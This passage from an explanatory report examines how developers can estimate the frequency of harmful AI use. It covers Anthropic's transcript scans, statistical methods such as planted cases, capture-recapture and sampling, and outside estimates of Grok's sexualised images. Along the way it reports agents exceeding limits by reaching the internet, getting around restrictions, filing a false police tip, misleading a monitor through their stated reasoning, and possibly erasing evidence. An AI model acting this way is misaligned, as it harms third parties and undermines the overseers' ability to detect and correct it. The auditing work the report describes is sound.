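Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. They came from its Frontier Red Team (a group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, the logs of helper agents doing work delegated by a main agent, and other sources. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

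At the invented prices above, a language model could read 9.2 million transcripts for $184,000, compared with $9.6 million for all 481 million. At ten minutes per transcript, people would need more than 750 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. Its headline is misleading, however, because Anthropic knew of all four incidents before the wide scan began, and the scan found no fifth.

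All these transcripts were the company's own test, training and internal records, not customers' chats, so they don't show how often Claude did anything similar for customers. Anthropic had also run the tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models. Even within the company's records, the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The first scan found six harmful runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500. With the one run from the fourth incident included, the rate across the wide scan was seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. This rate is lower mainly because the wide scan included a huge number of records from settings where such an incident was unlikely. A developer can therefore make almost any harm look rare by searching more irrelevant records.

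The search for the January incident also depended on Anthropic keeping the transcript for seven months, far longer than it normally keeps customers' API content.

The wide scan's result covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity", so it did not mean that Claude had done nothing else wrong. A month after Anthropic reported the scan, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour, some of them on the websites of US government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the four incidents and said that the cases it had identified so far had minimal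 real-world impact.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to random websites to complete tasks there. On 18 July the model submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on 28 September, nearly three weeks after it had reported the wide scan, and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). If the transcript was among the 481 million transcripts scanned, the scan missed it or ranked it below the threshold. If it wasn't, even a search that wide left out some relevant records.

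### Four out of four

Finding all four known incidents again is evidence that the wide scan worked, but four is a small number. If a scan has sensitivity *s*, meaning it catches each incident independently with probability *s*, it catches all four with probability *s*⁴. A scan with 80% sensitivity would catch all four 41% of the time, and one with 60% sensitivity would do so 13% of the time.

The lower 95% confidence limit is the sensitivity at which the scan would catch all four incidents only 5% of the time. Solving *s*⁴ = 0.05 gives a sensitivity of about 47%, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a scan that misses slightly more than half of all such incidents.

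Counting runs instead of incidents adds little evidence, because four of the seven harmful runs were repeats of one test against one target. A filter that caught the first would very probably catch the other three. If the scan flagged all seven runs, the limit would be 0.05^(1/7), or 65%, but that calculation treats the runs as independent.

The limit also affects how reassuring the absence of a fifth incident is. If the searched transcripts contained *U* undiscovered incidents, a scan with sensitivity *s* would miss all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*U*. At a sensitivity of 47%, it would miss four undiscovered incidents about 8% of the time and five about 4% of the time, so it would be hard to rule out four. At 90%, it would miss two only 1% of the time. The true sensitivity may well be nearer 90% than 47%, but four cases are too few to establish that.

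A more serious problem than the small number is that the calculation treats the four incidents as a random sample of all the incidents in the archive, when they are the ones that earlier searches had found. All four also happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company, in which the prompt said that there was no internet access but a set-up mistake had left it open. Anthropic knew all this when it widened the search. A scan could find every incident of that kind and still miss, for example, an agent that misused an internal tool whose log shows no web address. Re-finding 400 similar incidents would narrow the interval but would not solve this problem.

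### Planting known cases

A better test is to plant harmful transcripts in the archive and count how many the scan finds. The team running the scan shouldn't know which transcripts are planted or how many. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

The developer can choose how many test cases to plant. If the scan finds all ten of ten planted cases, the lower 95% limit on its sensitivity for such cases is 74%. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% with the same confidence, the scan must find 29 of 29, and to show at least 95%, it must find 59 of 59. A scan that misses a few cases can still give a useful estimate. If it finds 90 of 100, its sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%.

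The developer can also choose which kinds of cases to plant, for example by translating a confirmed harmful use into other languages, moving it into a much longer transcript, or replacing the obvious words with euphemisms. If the scan then finds 48 of 50 English cases but only 20 of 50 Hindi ones, the two separate rates are much more useful than the overall figure of 68%. The developer should improve the filter for Hindi and run it again.

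If staff add the planted cases to the list of transcripts that the filter is about to read, they test only the filter and the stages after it. Such a test would not have revealed the missing set in Anthropic's first scan. To test the choice of records, someone has to put the cases into the original logs, across different teams and partners, before the scanning team decides where to search. Each planted case needs a hidden label so that staff can see at which stage it disappeared, and so that nobody later counts it as a real harmful use or tries to notify an invented victim.

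Planted cases still cover only the harmful uses that somebody has thought of. They may also be easier to find than real ones, because people who write examples of harmful requests tend to make them clearly harmful. A developer can partly correct for this by having people outside the scanning team write the cases, or by copying the details of real complaints.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the transcripts the filter rejected, which will include kinds of harm that nobody imagined. But this method has the same limit as Cloudflare's search for leaked passwords. If Anthropic had read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that its first stage did not escalate and found nothing harmful, the rest could still have contained about 470,000 harmful ones.

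### Estimating what two searches missed

Another method, which needs no planted cases, compares the findings of two independent searches of the same records to see how much they overlap. Ecologists call it capture–recapture and use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

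For transcripts, suppose that the first search finds *n*₁ harmful uses, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same. The second search has then found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the cases that the first one found. If it found the same share of all *N* harmful uses, then *n*₂ = *N* × *m*/*n*₁, which rearranges to:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For example, a keyword search finds 60 harmful uses and a language model finds 50 in the same transcripts, with 30 on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 115. The two lists contain 80 different cases, so about 20 remain undiscovered. The overlap also gives the sensitivity of each search. The keyword search finds 30 of the language model's 50 cases, or 60%, and the language model finds 30 of the keyword search's 60, or 50%.

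The formula works only if the cases one search misses are no harder than the others for the second search to find. In practice, some cases are harder for any search to find. Suppose there are 200 harmful uses, half easy to find and half hard, and each search finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
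| Found by the first search | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by the second search | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 125 |

The developer would estimate a total of 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125, from the combined lists. It has already found 115 different cases, so it would conclude that only ten remain, when 85 actually do. The overlap is large because both searches found the same easy cases.

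If staff can tell which cases are hard to find, perhaps because they are all in one language, they can make a separate estimate for each group and add the results. In the table this gives the correct total of 200. But the estimate for the hard cases depends on a single case that both searches found. If both had happened to find two of the same cases, the estimate would have been 50, and if they had found none in common, the formula would have divided by zero. The estimates also leave out any kind of case that neither search can find, however common it is.

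The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one search covers mostly weekdays and the other mostly weekends, because the two will have few cases in common. It also happens if the second team skips everything the first team has already found.

Applying the formula to Anthropic's two scans gives no evidence that they found every incident. The first scan found three incidents and the second found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. But the formula always returns the larger count when one search finds everything the other found. The scans were also not independent, because Anthropic already knew of the four incidents when it designed the second.

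Two searches are especially likely to miss the same cases if they use the same language model or both rely on the agent's account of its actions. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed one of the four incidents because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless.

Transcripts can also be false. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. No agent in these cases effectively erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so an agent that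 erased the evidence well would be less likely to appear in it.

The second search should therefore use a different kind of evidence where possible. A firewall log, for instance, records which outside computers a test machine contacted, regardless of what the agent wrote. Complaints from outside are also independent of the developer's records, but there may be very few. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed that a model had been in its systems.

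## Estimating the rate from a sample

A developer can estimate the total number of harmful uses without finding every one. Staff can read a random sample of the records and multiply the share that is harmful by the total number of requests, much as outside researchers did with Grok's images. But harmful uses are usually rare, so a random sample may contain almost none.

The calculations below all use one invented service. It received 50 million requests during the exposure window, and 5,000 of them, or one in 10,000, were harmful. The developer knows the total and wants to estimate how many were harmful.

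### Reading requests at random

If reviewers read 10,000 random requests, they will find one harmful use on average. They have a 37% chance of finding exactly one and the same chance of finding none. Finding one gives the correct estimate of 5,000 harmful uses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 130 to 28,000.

Finding none still gives an upper limit. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance that *n* random requests contain no harmful use is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the prevalence at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is where *np* = 3:

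upper limit on prevalence = 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if a sample of 10,000 requests contains no harmful ones, the prevalence could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That would mean 15,000 harmful uses, three times the true number.

A narrower interval requires finding more harmful uses. With *k* harmful uses in the sample, the margin of error is roughly 2/√*k* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 100 harmful uses. Here that means reading a million requests, which at one minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

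### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier can process all 50 million requests. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful requests (its *sensitivity*) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its *false-positive rate*). It would flag 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

If the developer knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the flags. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the share of requests flagged is

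observed rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, the observed rate is 0.10899%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 89.9% gives 0.01%, or 5,000 harmful uses.

The answer is right only because both error rates are exactly right. If the developer had put the false-positive rate at 0.11% instead of 0.10%, it would have estimated minus 560 harmful uses, and at 0.09% it would have estimated about 10,600. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises it only to about 5,600.

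*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same imbalance for a related method. An error in the false-positive rate matters (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as an equally large error in sensitivity, or about 10,000 times as much when *p* is one in 10,000.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, faces this problem when it measures the prevalence of rule-breaking posts each day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's engineers write the instructions for their labelling model to keep false positives low, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable. They normally publish the uncorrected rate internally, but as a rule of thumb they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured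 prevalence. In the example, the false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured prevalence, so a correction is essential but very unreliable.

Measuring the false-positive rate more accurately is rarely worth the effort for a harm this rare. Reviewers would have to check about 384,000 harmless requests to know the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, and the estimated number of harmful requests would still be uncertain by about 5,600 either way. If they instead read 384,000 random requests and counted the harmful ones, they would find about 38, and the estimate would be uncertain by about 1,600 either way.

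The correction can also give wide intervals for common behaviour if few hand-labelled examples are available. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used it to estimate how often 17 models agreed with authoritarian statements in written answers rated by other models. The estimate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 52.4%, with a 95% interval from 34.4% to 100%. That interval includes the uncertainty about the raters' error rates, which many published intervals leave out.

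### Sampling flagged and unflagged requests separately

Reviewers can use *stratified sampling* to avoid assuming any error rates. They divide the requests into groups, sample at random within each group, scale each result up to the size of its group and add the results. The natural groups here are the requests that the classifier flagged and those it didn't.

If reviewers read 1,000 of the 54,500 flagged requests, they will find about 83 harmful ones. That gives an estimate of about 4,500 harmful uses among all the flagged requests, with a margin of error of 930 either way. Without the classifier, they would have to read about a million requests to get a similar margin.

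The classifier missed 500 harmful uses among the 49.9 million requests it did not flag. If reviewers read 5,000 of those requests, they will almost certainly find no harmful uses. By the rule of three, the unflagged group could then still contain up to 30,000. The total could be anywhere from about 3,600 to 35,000, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged requests. If reviewers read 50,000 and still found none, the upper limit for the unflagged group would fall only to 3,000.

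The standard rule divides the reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. In this example, about 91% of the reviews should go to the unflagged group, though reviewers may be tempted to spend most of their time on flagged requests, where they find more. An equal split can also waste effort when the outcome is common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of a model's exam answers, grouped by how confident the model said it was. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 when larger groups got more.

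In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many of about 5 million Texas police crash reports mentioned a pregnant person in the crash. They split the reports into those flagged by a word list and those not flagged. The list flagged 6,840 reports, and a model that answers preset questions with probabilities read them all and confirmed 5,333. The model also read a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports and marked 45 as positive. Human readers checked 42 of these and confirmed 14, which implied about 148 missed reports statewide. The final estimate was 5,467, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

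The Rogan–Gladen correction was applied only to the flagged reports, about 78% of which were genuine. Only about one in 1,000 of all 5 million reports was genuine, so if the correction had been applied to all of them, a tiny error in the specificity would have thrown the estimate off by more than the number of genuine reports.

The developer in the example could do the same with its unflagged requests. A language model could read a million of them, and people could check whatever it marks as harmful. The million would contain about ten harmful uses. If the model found them all, the estimate would be 500 misses, with an interval from about 240 to 920, instead of a limit of 30,000. But the language model may miss the same harmful requests that the classifier missed. Rafe and Das tested for this by having people read 1,446 unflagged reports, including all those that the model had come closest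 to marking as positive. They found no further pregnancies, but up to about 133 more could have remained statewide among the reports about which the model was somewhat uncertain.

### Using the classifier's scores

Most classifiers score each request and flag those above a threshold, so reviewers can concentrate on requests just below it. Suppose that 450 of the 500 misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests. A random sample of 5,000 from all the unflagged requests would include only about ten from that group. If reviewers instead take 4,000 of their 5,000 requests from the group, they will find about 18 harmful uses. They can then estimate that the group contains 450 harmful uses, with an interval from about 270 to 710.

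The other 1,000 reviews have to cover 49.8 million low-scoring requests. Reviewers will probably find no harmful requests in that sample, but as many as 150,000 could still go undetected, more than before. Sampling by score narrows the estimate where the score is informative, but it can't establish that low-scoring requests are harmless.

Planted cases are better evidence about the harmful requests that the classifier misses. If it catches 90 of 100 planted harmful requests, its estimated sensitivity is 90%. Dividing the 4,500 harmful uses among the flagged requests by 90% gives an estimated total of 5,000, with a margin of about 1,100 once the uncertainty about the sensitivity is included. This is much narrower than a range up to 35,000, but it holds only if the planted requests are as hard to catch as the real ones.

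Pinterest samples each post with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, rather than using a fixed threshold. It then weights each sampled post by the inverse of that probability, as a service does when it samples requests at collection. This weighting means that inaccurate risk scores widen the interval but do not bias the estimate. Dobi and colleagues found that samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation with a prevalence of 0.5%, the interval was 46% narrower.

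Relying on the score too heavily has the opposite effect. When they raised the score to the fourth power, so that the sample consisted almost entirely of high-scoring posts, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A harmful post with a low score then rarely enters the sample, but when it does, it counts for a huge number of others. Kish's *effective sample size* is a useful warning sign:

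effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 90 requests have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 100, the 100 requests provide only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample that the machine has also labelled. The average disagreement in that sample shows how far off the machine is, and the analyst subtracts it from the machine's overall rate:

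estimated rate = machine rate on all requests − (machine rate − human rate) on the sample

In the example, people label 10,000 random requests. The classifier flags about 11 of these, ten of them wrongly. Scaled up to all requests, the disagreement between the classifier and the people is about 49,500 requests. Subtracting that from the classifier's total of 54,500 gives an estimate of 5,000.

That is right on average, but each false flag in the sample stands for 5,000 requests, and the sample could easily contain six or fifteen of them instead of ten. The margin is about 31,000 either way, three times as large as if the developer had ignored the classifier and used only the human labels. A refined version called PPI++ prevents this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ:

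estimated rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (machine rate on all requests − machine rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine labels. The best λ here is about 0.08, because only about 8% of the flags are correct.

How much the machine helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without the machine. If people label *n* of *N* requests, that number is

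effective labels = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Most of the example classifier's flags are wrong, so its ρ² is only about 0.07 despite a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. With its help, 10,000 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 10,800 human labels would give alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a machine judge not worth using below 0.2.

The method is much more useful on the flagged requests, where harm is common. Suppose a language model classifies all 54,500 of them with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Its ρ² is then about 0.7, so 1,000 human labels combined with the model's labels give about as much precision as 3,200 human labels alone, and the margin of 930 shrinks to about 520. The developer would still have to handle the unflagged requests separately.

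### How well the corrections work in practice

Several papers from 2026 test these methods with a language model as the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. For three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, they had two language models judge the same answers. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated a random 10% of the human votes as known, calculated a 90% interval for one model's share of the votes, and checked whether it contained the true share.

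| Method | Intervals containing the true share | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | From nearly 100% down to 0% | |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

The uncorrected intervals did well only when the judge's errors happened to cancel out. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, but an interval 76 points wide is almost useless. Chen and colleagues also proved that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

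Poorly scaled judge scores can make the plain method far less accurate than using human labels alone. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a test with 100 human labels in which the method's mean squared error was about 350 times that of the labels alone. Rescaling the scores to match the human labels eliminated the excess error, but the method was then only 2.4% better than using no judge.

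An accurate judge doesn't always reduce the amount of human labelling needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's exam answers, in 56 pairs, and compared the number of human labels needed to correct each judge with the number needed to check the answers directly. The judge saved labels in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its judgments would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a judge could reach a similar accuracy by accepting every answer. The comparison favoured the judges, because it left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure their error rates.

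Shen and colleagues made estimates from a small number of labels more accurate by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. In tests on several tasks, including estimating how often a small model gave unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. If the range is wrong, the method introduces a small bias.

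Mistakes of this kind matter most when a developer compares a repaired capability with the old one. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference, where a sound test would find one 5% of the time. In one case, the test found a difference about 37% of the time even though the judge agreed closely with people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The corrected tests stayed close to 5%, as long as the human-labelled items were a random sample. Arawjo also warns against using those same items to adjust the judge's instructions, because the judge will then look more accurate than it is.

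These results don't apply directly to rare harms. Chen and colleagues' real examples had win rates close to 50%, and no simulated prevalence was below 10%. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each version compared, but if one use in 10,000 is harmful, only about one in 330 random samples of 30 uses would contain a harmful one.

### When a few accounts cause most of the harm

When the developer samples whole accounts, the interval for the window's total depends heavily on whether 5,000 people or five made the harmful requests, but it doesn't when reviewers draw requests one at a time at random.

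Suppose the 50 million requests came from a million accounts and that 50 of these accounts made all 5,000 harmful requests, 100 each. A random sample of 1% of accounts has a 61% chance of including none of the 50, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 31% chance of including exactly one, which gives an estimate of 10,000.

In the second case, an analyst who treated the 100 harmful requests as independent would report an interval from about 8,000 to 12,000, which is far too narrow and doesn't contain the true number. All 100 requests came from one account, so they count as one observation. Even if the analyst knew that every such account made 100 harmful requests, the interval would run from about 250 to 56,000.

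The usual remedy is to calculate one total per account and base the interval on how much those totals vary. A common method is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples of accounts from the original sample and recalculates the estimate each time. With only one or two harmful accounts, however, the bootstrap can't reflect the harmful accounts that the sample missed, so the developer needs a larger sample.

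Even if a developer samples requests individually, the rate from one period may not hold in another. If one account made half of the harmful requests and then left, the rate would halve without any change to the model. A developer that had just released a repair could easily credit the repair with the drop.

Clustering also makes heavy users easier to find. In the example, each of the 50 accounts would have about 90 flagged requests, while the average harmless account would have 0.05. The developer could read everything from accounts with many flags and sample only the rest, which would remove most of the uncertainty. It couldn't assume that the heavily flagged accounts were harmful without reading them, because false positives cluster too. A crime novelist, for example, may trigger the classifier with every chapter.

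Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first, and then views from each user, to estimate how many people saw harmful material rather than how often it appeared.

### What the platforms publish

Social media companies have published estimates of this kind for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes *prevalence*, based on a sample of the content that people see. YouTube publishes a *violative view rate*, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. It samples views and sends the videos to reviewers, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Both measures count views rather than posts, so a video with a million views counts a million times as much as a video with one. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only one other platform that published prevalence, Snap, and noted that Facebook's exact method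 was unclear.

Meta still publishes its figures, but since March 2026 it has done so twice a year. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year reports that nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. If 0.07–0.08% were a 95% interval from a simple random sample, Meta would have needed more than a million labelled views.

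A change in such a figure may come from the way a company measures it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% because the company had improved its reviewers' training and procedures, which changed how they labelled the samples. The same page announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with the next reports. Meta credits the later fall in nudity on Facebook to language models that improved its enforcement, but outsiders can't tell whether the new way of measuring also contributed. An AI developer can avoid this problem by having the same reviewers label old and new requests together, without knowing which are which.

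YouTube first published its rate in April 2021, when it was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 (YouTube, 2021). Google had an outside expert at Analysis Group, a consultancy, review the sampling and statistics. The company was still using the measure in June 2025, when Google's log, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, noted that stricter rules on gambling content had raised the rate slightly. The log has entries up to December 2025 and doesn't mention an end to the measure.

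NZ Herald reported that, at the launch, YouTube declined to give the total number of views of the offending videos. Even a rate of 0.17% means 1.7 million views in every billion. If a developer publishes the prevalence of harmful uses but not the number of requests, readers likewise can't calculate how many harmful uses there were.

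## Outside estimates of what Grok's image feature produced

Outsiders could estimate both a rate and a total for Grok because it answered X users' requests in public posts that anyone could collect, count and sample. X and xAI hold the full records but appear never to have published a count.

### Seventeen days on X

In late December 2025, Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the platform with Grok in one click. Use took off on 29 December, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online hate. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine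 days before Musk shared the picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited the feature to paying users. Futurism pointed out that those users could still undress people with it. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions under which Grok's X account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. A separate block on generating pictures of real people in bikinis applied only where such pictures are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

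Neither step covered Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app still undressed real people. The research group AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the app and website would produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than anything Grok made on X. So 14 January ended the exposure window only for Grok's account on X, if at all. The main estimates stop earlier, on 8 January.

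### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to all the images gives about 3.0 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute.

Chance differences between samples hardly matter here. The 95% confidence interval extends about 30,000 either way, from 2.97 to 3.03 million.

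Labelling errors could matter ten times as much. The group reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool. F1 is a kind of average of sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct), so it doesn't show whether the tool flags too much or too little. If the score holds for this sample and every mistake was a false flag, only about 11,760 of the sampled images were sexualised, which gives 2.7 million in all. If every mistake was instead a miss, about 14,360 were sexualised, which gives 3.3 million.

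The definition matters even more. The group counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. This covers both a picture of a woman whom a stranger stripped to a transparent bikini and one of a man who asked to see himself in swimming trunks.

The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell which images showed invented people, people who had agreed, or people who were already in a bikini in the original. If a third of the images fell into one of those groups, the number of real people undressed without consent would be a million lower, a difference more than thirty times the sampling margin.

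Some evidence suggests that consent was rare. For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. Words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini" were common in the image requests. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image, but many of the rest were questions, so the 97.5% cannot be applied to the 3 million images.

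Later accounts have left out these limits. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Investigate Elon Musk’s Grok for Spreading Rampant Non-Consensual, Sexualized Content* (2026) includes a warning that the "millions" of images probably qualify as non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The estimate does not support applying either description to the full total.

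### Why The New York Times counted 1.2 million fewer

Conger and colleagues took the number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether each one was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

| Estimate | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
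| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 at random | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | About 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

If the newspaper's 525,000 images were a random sample, the sampling error in its total would be only about 6,000 either way, so a bigger sample would not have made the two totals agree.

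The different dates explain little of the gap. Applying the campaign group's 65% to the newspaper's 4.4 million images gives 2.86 million, about 140,000 fewer than the group's own total. Leaving out men explains more. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If the same was true of the 2.86 million images, about 2.3 million showed women, a further reduction of 540,000.

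The remaining difference of about half a million presumably comes from how each team defined and detected sexual images. The newspaper called its estimate conservative, and its second model may well have excluded many images of ordinary swimsuits that the campaign group counted.

Bouchaud's 53% is lower than 65% partly because the sample began four days before the editing feature became popular. The figure is also based only on clothing, so it excludes images of fully dressed people in sexual poses.

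Two smaller studies gave figures much further apart. The researcher Genevieve Oh studied 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January and calculated that 85% of its images were sexualised, TechSpot reported. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. The campaign group's average was about 190 times higher, but Copyleaks counted only the images it judged non-consensual in the stream it was watching.

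All this makes "a few million sexualised images on X" a sound description and "three million victims" a false one.

### Images of children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the estimate is roughly 23,000, with a 95% interval from 19,000 to 28,000. Because this estimate is based on so few images, its relative uncertainty is about twenty times that of the estimate for all sexualised images.

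Labelling errors probably make this count too low. Researchers checked by hand that each person was clearly under 18, which would have removed most adults. But they checked only images selected by an AI-assisted process, so the count omits any children that process missed. It also omits under-18s who could pass for adults, such as a sixteen-year-old who looks nineteen. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which may have kept some of the worst images out of the count.

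The AI Forensics figures vary widely depending on which images are counted. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, in any clothing. Bouchaud reviewed those by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. Scaled to 4.6 million images, the first count would be 92,000 and the second about 7,000.

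Chance can't explain the difference between 30 and 101 in samples of the same size. The earlier dates may account for some of it. Bouchaud also looked only at images of people Gemini had already marked as young, and did not describe the collection as random.

In December 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) restated the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of the estimate's interval, not its minimum, although the gaps in the labelling make a higher number plausible. The campaign group's definition also includes images of a child in a swimsuit, which the law may not treat as abuse material.

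### What outsiders could not see

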